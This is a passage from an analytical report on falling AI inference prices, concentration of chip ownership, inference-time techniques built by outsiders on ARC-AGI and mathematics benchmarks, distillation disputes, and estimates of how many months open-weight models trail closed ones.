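| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

For open-weight models, the price fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues expect these models' prices to stay close to the cost of the chips because anyone can host them. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better models and software. That estimate uses only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

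Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times more inference, the new record-holder costs ten times more to run than the last one. This second estimate is weaker because each benchmark had only five to seven data points for record-holding models. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while closed models mostly held the best scores. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, access to the strongest systems may narrow to users with large budgets.

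Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different method and found a much slower fall. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the average price per token changed at constant capability. This capability-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from companies introducing better models at similar prices. The capability-adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

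Zhu's result covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. A buyer who switches to the best offer every few months will see costs fall at a rate closer to the Gundlach figure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates an even faster fall of 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the research behind that number tracks the cheapest route to each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

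The price of a completed task matters most for inference-time techniques, and Zhu found no clear trend in it. All twelve of his intervals include zero, and he withdrew a result on this question from an earlier version of the paper. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so he can't refute the 13-fold estimate with this data.

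Progress may not depend on the rising costs at the frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the longest tasks that models complete more than half the time for less than a set fraction of what a human would cost. Progress was just as fast with this limit as without it. Gundlach and colleagues found partly similar results. When they held cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast, but the limit made much less difference in mathematics and software.

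Falling prices help outsiders most with problems that the leading models could already solve a year or two ago. Anyone who needs the best results available now has to pay the current price, and by the time that price has fallen, the frontier providers will probably be selling something better.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone owns around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it on chips that Google designed.

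OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier providers, own hardly any of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI therefore estimates chip use separately from chip ownership. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
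|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million in January, so their share was at most about two-fifths. The rest includes capacity used for recommendation systems, advertising and other cloud customers, so most of it isn't idle and available for outsiders to rent.

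No university or small company comes near the five developers in computing power, even at the low end of the intervals. Inference for customers also takes up a large part of the developers' computing power. In 2025, it used about half of OpenAI's, and research and training used the rest. A provider that sells more inference has less capacity left for developing its next model unless it rents more chips.

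Frontier providers that rent their chips have limited control over the supply, because the cloud companies that own the chips can rent to anyone who pays, including a company that hosts open-weight models. But some owners also compete in the same market. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own models, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google. An outsider who needs thousands of chips may have to rent them from a competitor, and has to outbid customers who sign contracts worth billions.

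### What hosting companies change

Without hosting companies, a user of Kimi K3 would have to rent at least one large server, however little they used it. A host spreads that cost over many customers and sells the output by the token, so someone can buy a single $27 task without paying $35,000 for a month of server time. Processing many users' tokens together also lowers the host's cost per token. Anyone with the weights and the chips can enter this market, so a host can't charge much more than its costs for long if others have spare capacity.

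The hosts include specialists such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI, as well as the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that these cloud companies sell access to open-weight models alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip owners can therefore earn money from inference-time techniques whichever kind of model people prefer.

Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*, a newsletter article written from an investor's point of view, names owners of computing power as the first to gain from open models. It also reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 service within 48 hours of launch because it lacked GPUs. Free weights let other companies serve customers the developer can't, but only if those companies can get GPUs.

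Someone who buys an open-weight model's tokens from a hosting company also gets only the controls that the host offers. Moonshot's own service lets customers read K3's reasoning traces, whereas OpenAI hides those of its models. Moonshot also tells developers in K3's model card to send the traces back in full with the next request. To change the weights, though, a customer needs either a host that sells training or a rented server.

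Renting is harder in some places than in others. Gomes cites 2024 research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs, and a later estimate that the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Users elsewhere can still buy tokens from abroad, but they must send their data to a foreign company. If they can't accept that, they are usually limited to a model small enough for the machines they already have.

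## What inference-time techniques have outsiders built?

University groups, small companies and at least one man working alone have built inference-time techniques that set records in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. Some used published weights, some rented closed models, and some trained a model on a closed model's outputs. A frontier provider can withdraw a rented model or try to stop people from copying its outputs, but nobody can recall published weights.

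### DeepSeek-R1 and the groups that followed

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and showed that a model trained to reason at length did better the longer it reasoned, but it hid the reasoning traces and did not publish the training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was about as good at mathematics, and published a paper explaining how to train such a model.

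DeepSeek gave V3, a model it had already pre-trained, problems whose answers software could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. An early version, R1-Zero, was given no examples of good reasoning to imitate during this training. R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers, although the reward did not depend on length.

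DeepSeek was an outsider to OpenAI but had substantial resources, having trained V3 on about 2,000 NVIDIA chips. Much smaller groups reproduced parts of the result within weeks. TinyZero, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same kind of reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle for about $30. The model learned to propose answers, check them and try again. The task was narrow, but the experiment showed that reproducing the basic effect did not require a large company or a stronger model.

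The s1 project, led by Stanford researchers, trained an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, a stronger model. Training took less than half an hour on 16 chips. To lengthen the reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which often made it recheck its work. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME math exam from 50% to 57%.

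After R1, groups that wanted reasoning traces could get them from an open-weight model. The s1 team used R1's traces for the next version of s1. DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. It improved the model with further reinforcement learning and reported that the result beat o1-preview in competition mathematics. OpenAI had the idea first, but within about six months outsiders were building on one another's work as well as on OpenAI's.

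### Recombining a model's own attempts

Later groups went beyond reproducing o1. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines repeated attempts with longer reasoning. Many of the researchers work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

The model first writes 16 solutions to a problem. The software then draws 16 random sets of four from these solutions. For each set, it gives the model the problem and the four solutions and prompts it to write a better one. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats. In the main tests, the model wrote ten rounds of solutions, or 160 per problem, and the software picked one of the last 16 at random as the answer. No outside checker evaluates the solutions, so the method depends on the model recognising good steps.

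This can beat voting when, for example, only one of the 16 solutions is right. Majority voting will almost certainly reject that solution. But each solution appears in four of the new sets on average, so if the model adopts the right one more than a quarter of the time when it sees it, the expected number of right solutions grows from round to round. On a problem that the model solves on 5% of attempts, all 16 solutions are wrong about 44% of the time (0.95^16), and the model then has only the correct steps in failed attempts to build an answer from.

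Venkatraman and colleagues ran the method on an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They compared it with majority voting over the same number of solutions.

| Method | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | SuperGPQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Repeated revision of one answer | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
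| Majority voting | 68.3% | 35.0% | Not tested | 48.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

With the method, the small model matched DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (high) on some tests and beat them on others. The larger models didn't use the method, so the result shows how much a small model can gain from extra compute, not that it is as good as they are. On the AIME, plain voting alone produced most of the gain. On the knowledge test, voting did slightly better than the method, perhaps because rewriting an answer does little for a model that doesn't know the fact.

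Because the team had the weights, it could also train the model. After ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, the model was worse at recombining solutions, and it did worse with the method than the original had on four of five tests. When the training problems also included sets of four candidate solutions to combine, the new model beat the original on four of five. This suggests that outsiders as well as providers can fit a model to a technique, at least if the model is small, although this team had computing time from Canada's national research network and a centre run by the US Department of Energy.

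The method also works on a closed model, Gemini 3 Flash. Google's service returns only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the team used those in place of the full traces. The score on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 still rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, though the full traces might have helped more.

### Training a model on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a technique that requires access to a model's weights, or at least to a service that trains them. TTT-Discover trains a model on one unsolved problem to try to find a single record-breaking solution, even if that makes the model worse at everything else.

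The model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published. At each of 50 steps, the software picks eight earlier solutions as starting points and the model writes 64 attempts to improve on each, for a total of 25,600 attempts. The software scores every attempt, for example by timing a program. It then adjusts a small set of weights added to the model and uses the updated model in the next step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but setting a record takes only one exceptional attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. Suppose 63 of the 64 attempts score 0.5 and one scores 0.6. With β = 50, the best attempt gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of each of the others, which is 70% of the total. With β near zero, it would get about 1/64. A large β makes training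 unstable early on, so the software adjusts β during training. It also favours starting points that have led to a high best score, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The work covered mathematics, GPU programs, programming contests and cell data analysis. The table compares some of the results with those of the same model making 25,600 separate attempts without training.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Same model, no training | TTT-Discover |
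|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul GPU program on an H100, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode GPU program on an MI300X, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,654 | None | 2,286 | 1,669 |

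The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized sets so that the most common difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs as rarely as possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches with a model whose weights stay fixed, held the previous AI record. Repeated attempts without training beat that record and accounted for more than a third of the total improvement over it. Training mattered much more for the GPU programs. The best TriMul program was about four times slower than the best human entry without training and 15% faster with it.

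The system fell short of the record on the second inequality, and its MLA-Decode program was no faster than the best human one. On circle packing, a geometry problem, it only matched earlier results. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0, which was far from Google's best model by January 2026, so the comparison is between methods and does not show that an open model had overtaken the closed ones.

The work cost about $500 per problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't need their own cluster, because they used Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines that trains open-weight models for customers. The team, from Stanford, the University of California, San Diego, NVIDIA and Together AI, published its code, so anyone with about $500 and a suitable problem can repeat the work. A suitable problem has a score that distinguishes a slightly better solution from a slightly worse one, which rules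 out much of science and nearly all everyday work.

Frontier providers can also use the method on their own, stronger models, which customers can't train without the owner's permission.

### Poetiq, Johan Land and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Many outsiders don't use open weights. The best-documented cases come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation scores selected systems on puzzles it keeps semi-private.

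Poetiq, a small company, had the highest verified score when ARC Prize published the results of its 2025 contest. Its system uses someone else's model to propose a solution, evaluate it and try again in a loop. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the best commercial model without such a system scored 37.6%. The loop also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq had announced a higher result, claiming to have passed the human average of 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The company published the Gemini system's code and also ran its method on other models. One version used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and cost less than one cent per problem, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

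Johan Land, an independent researcher, did better still with a system that requests up to 29 solutions to each puzzle (Land, 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*). Some requests present the grids as text, some present them as a picture, and some ask for a program that transforms one grid into the other. The pictures are slightly distorted because the models seemed to go back to reasoning cell by cell when given exact ones. If the early solutions agree, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges, reading all the solutions with their explanations and choosing the two most likely to be right. They may also put together a new solution.

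Land built the system this way because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. In his own run on the public puzzles, the judges got seven more of the 167 test grids right than majority voting would have, a gain of about 4 percentage points. The judges accounted for 13% of the total cost. The system beat the best single models by much more than that gain, so most of its lead probably came from having many varied solutions to choose from. Land also found that repeatedly refining an answer made results worse by reducing that variety, although refinement is the core of Poetiq's method.

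The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 each, or about $4,700 for all 120. The next entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. On 12 February, Google reported 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode.

One person's work supports the case for outsiders. Over a few months, using AI tools to help write the code, he got results that the providers' own products did not match until about two months after he submitted. He could also combine models from three competing companies, which none of them is likely to offer, although 21 of the 29 solutions came from GPT-5.2. He could not see any model's hidden reasoning, so he asked each model to explain its answer in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it.

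The case for the providers is that a single release ended Land's lead, at $13.62 per puzzle, about a third of his cost. An earlier version of Deep Think had scored only 45.1%, at $77.16 per puzzle. Land expects the gap between a system like his and the best model inside it to narrow as models improve. He also depended on the providers' services during testing. ARC Prize ran the semi-private test in a privacy mode of OpenAI's service that disables tools, so the models could not run and correct their programs. In the public run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors.

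Google has another kind of advantage on this benchmark. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although the request mentioned neither colours nor ARC. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. The same may be true of the Gemini models in the outsiders' systems, so the scores of Deep Think and of those systems probably overstate how well they would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

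### The same method on weak and strong models

Outsiders went back to work on the newer models within weeks. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) applies the same method and instructions to one open-weight model and two closed ones. Imbue, a small AI company, took some of its first ideas from Poetiq's published prompts.

In Imbue's method, each candidate solution is a short Python program. The software starts with a program that returns the grid unchanged. It then repeatedly picks a program from a growing pool, shows the model which cells came out wrong, and asks it to improve the program. Better programs are more likely to be picked. A quarter of the time, the software gives the model three programs to combine. Nine-tenths of a program's score depends on how well it reproduces the example grids. The rest depends on a model's assessment of whether the rule carries over to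 the new grid, and on how simple the code is. The software stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score well enough.

| Model | Score alone | Score with the method | Share of failures removed | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

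This table can be read as favouring either open or closed models. Kimi K2.5, the open model, almost tripled its score, and its gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76 points to 61. But Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 88%, so it could gain at most 12 points, and the method removed a larger share of failures from stronger models. Even with the method, Kimi K2.5 only matched Gemini 3 Flash without it. Imbue measured these scores itself, on public puzzles, because ARC Prize had paused evaluations of new community entries.

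Two groups got similar results from Gemini 3 Flash with different methods. Imbue raised it from 34.0% to 61.4% by evolving programs, and the Mila team raised it from 37.8% to 59.3% by recombining written solutions. This is evidence against the idea that the gains depend on a secret. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, a frontier provider, reach a similar view in *Position*. They argue that better scaffolds are cheap compared with training, that groups with few resources have built some of the best, and that published recipes spread freely.

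ARC Prize expects providers to absorb the best general methods. It thinks outsiders will still set the best scores on particular tasks, because those scores depend on specialised knowledge and good ways to check answers. If so, outsiders will stay ahead on tasks they know better than the provider does, but any lead they gain in general reasoning will last only until the next stronger model comes out.

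### Small models and the second half of 2026

Another group of outsiders avoids both rented models and large open ones. In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, entries had to run on a limited budget, and the winners had to publish their code. The first-place team, NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per puzzle. It fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters and trained it further on each puzzle during the test. NVARC is only partly an outsider, since both of its members work for NVIDIA. But part of its system came from the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's prize for the best paper. That network has only 7 million parameters and improves its own answer over up to 16 passes.

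CompressARC, the third-placed paper, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters from random weights for each puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a home graphics card. It solved 20% of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. SOAR, in second place, has a language model search for programs and then trains it on the record of its own searches. This is a small version of the amplification and distillation loop that DeepMind used for Go. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 with open models. Software can check its programs against each puzzle's worked examples, so the result doesn't resolve Ord's doubt about fields where no such check exists.

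Similar work continued in September 2026 with Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, which describes a model with 75 million parameters that the technology company trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took just over four hours on one GPU. Eight such models together reached about 80% on the ARC-AGI-1 public puzzles but only 22% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers had set out to build a scoring function for an evolutionary search, but it worked less well than they had hoped. The model they wrote to supply it with candidate answers was the better result.

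ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, an agent built by Tufa Labs. The Duck uses a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The same approach helped the Duke University team's agents, which ran on much larger closed models. ARC Prize will announce the results of the full 2026 contest on 4 December.

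These small systems show that outsiders can make progress without help from a frontier provider. But none of them came near the ARC-AGI-2 scores that Land and Poetiq got from rented models, and the small systems can only solve ARC puzzles.

### How much did outsiders copy from closed models?

Open-weight models may get part of their ability from the closed models they compete with. If Kimi or DeepSeek learned to reason partly from the answers of Claude or GPT, a technique that runs on Kimi or DeepSeek still depends on a frontier provider's work. In that case, progress in open-weight models would slow if the providers found a way to prevent the copying.

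OpenAI made this accusation about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. During peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although V3's training data included web pages with some text written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Elon Musk and other critics replied that Anthropic had itself taken training data without permission, a complaint about fairness that doesn't dispute the copying.

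The US government has since taken the providers' side. The Manhattan Institute's policy paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which argues for more American open-weight releases, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. It also reports that several US agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling models on an industrial scale.

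These statements make it more likely that copying took place, but they don't show how much it contributed. The February figures come from Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't inspect, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 and too few to build a general model. But s1 used just 1,000 examples to change how a model reasons, so a small amount of copied text could matter a great deal late in training. R1-Zero and TinyZero showed that a model can also learn to reason by having its answers checked, without examples from a stronger model. Only the developers know how much they relied on each method.

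The objection also applies to some of the techniques much more than to others.

| Work | Needed published weights | Needed a rented closed model | Link to a closed model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No, DeepSeek trained its own base model | No | OpenAI alleged copying, and DeepSeek denied it |
| s1 | Yes (Qwen) | Only to write the examples | Trained on Gemini's reasoning |
| Recursive self-aggregation | Yes for Qwen | Yes for Gemini 3 Flash | None in the method itself |
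| TTT-Discover | Yes (gpt-oss) | No, but it used a paid training service | OpenAI published the model itself |
| Poetiq's and Land's best systems | No | Yes | Used the outputs as answers, not for training |
| Imbue's code evolution | Yes for Kimi K2.5 | Yes for Gemini | Anthropic accused Kimi's developer |
| CompressARC and Cognizant's model | No | No | None |

Most of these techniques are published procedures, so a ban on copying outputs would not take them away, but it could weaken the models they run on. TTT-Discover is the clearest case of a strong result with no known unauthorised copying behind it, but it depended on OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Copying may therefore help outsiders by improving Chinese open-weight models, but hurt them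 by giving American companies a reason to publish fewer of their own.

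## How far behind are open-weight models, and does extra inference close the gap?

In 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had four to eight months earlier. Estimates vary because organisations used different tests and different definitions of catching up. Extra inference can probably offset a gap of that size on some tasks, if the closed model doesn't get the same increase.

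### How to measure a gap in months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

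For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. By score alone, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it came out, and the lag grew daily until a better open-weight model was released.

Epoch's main estimate uses a more lenient comparison because the scores are uncertain. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose from four months to six.

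The gap in ability was 8 ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in points can change without the gap in months changing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60, but the gap would still have been 3.4 months if no closed model had improved since GPT-5.4.

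### Public and private tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap in May 2026 using tests that included private ones. DeepSeek's own figures showed its open-weight V4 Pro performing on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would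 succeed about 7% of the time.

The size of the difference depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Public or private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
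| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro came within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on these three public tests but was more than 30 points behind on the other two. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones.

A benchmark can also understate the gap because it is too easy, even if nobody trained for it. When every strong model scores above 90%, a test can't show much difference between them. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard security puzzles from a public platform, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

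Epoch says its estimate may also be too low because companies don't always release their strongest models and the index covers only models with enough public results. The gap can also be overestimated, because a hosting company can make an open-weight model look weaker than it is by running it with poor settings. To rule this out, CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

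CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Z.ai, the Chinese company that made GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The earlier evaluation had put V4 Pro eight months behind, but the gap may not have shrunk since then, because the GLM-5.2 evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done badly.

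### Cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The comparison covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and is limited to finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

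AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker has to work through in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. This result sets the upper end of AISI's overall range of four to seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models at cyber tasks, so V4 Pro's gap on this test was more than seven months, outside AISI's range. Long tasks may show a larger gap than short ones, although AISI has only a few simulated networks and treats this evidence as weaker.

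AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. On the other hand, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks were from February 2026. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and the GLM-5.2 result doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match them.

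Kimi K3 came out three months after those jumps and did not match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, in which a model must build a working attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The strongest models were able to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did so on none. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

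K3 looks closer to the frontier outside cyber tasks. ARC Prize reported that it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the 63% that CAISI measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a model a little over five months older. The two organisations average puzzle scores differently, so the comparison is rough.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

Most of the later estimates put the gap at around six or seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, but it compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones.

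Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American providers have made distillation harder. The article also gives recent scores on the Artificial Analysis index, 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That 18-point difference is twice the one in June, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so the two aren't directly comparable.

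### How much training is extra inference worth?

Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas proposed a common scale for training and inference, called the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a new technique raises this to 50%. If reaching 50% without the technique would have taken five times as much training compute, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

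They estimated this number for techniques such as tool use, better prompts, scaffolds and choosing among several answers. Most techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than twenty times. The models are now at least three years old. The gain also depends on the test, so a technique that helps a great deal in mathematics may help very little elsewhere.

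The value of extra inference can be measured on the same scale. Ord cites a range in which ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more pre-training, which matches an older Epoch AI estimate. If m times more inference is worth m^a times more training, then a is between about 0.48 (since 10^0.48 ≈ 3) and 1.

If the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^(4/12), or about 1.7, in four months. To close a four-month gap, an open-weight model then needs m^a = 1.7, which takes 1.7 to 3.1 times as much inference. If better algorithms also make each unit of training compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months, and the open-weight model needs 2.5 to 6.6 times as much inference.

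| Gap | Growth in training compute | Inference needed | Growth with better algorithms | Inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 1.7 to 3.1 times | 2.5-fold | 2.5 to 6.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.2-fold | 2.2 to 5.4 times | 3.9-fold | 3.9 to 17 times |
| 8 months | 2.9-fold | 2.9 to 9.5 times | 6.1-fold | 6.1 to 44 times |

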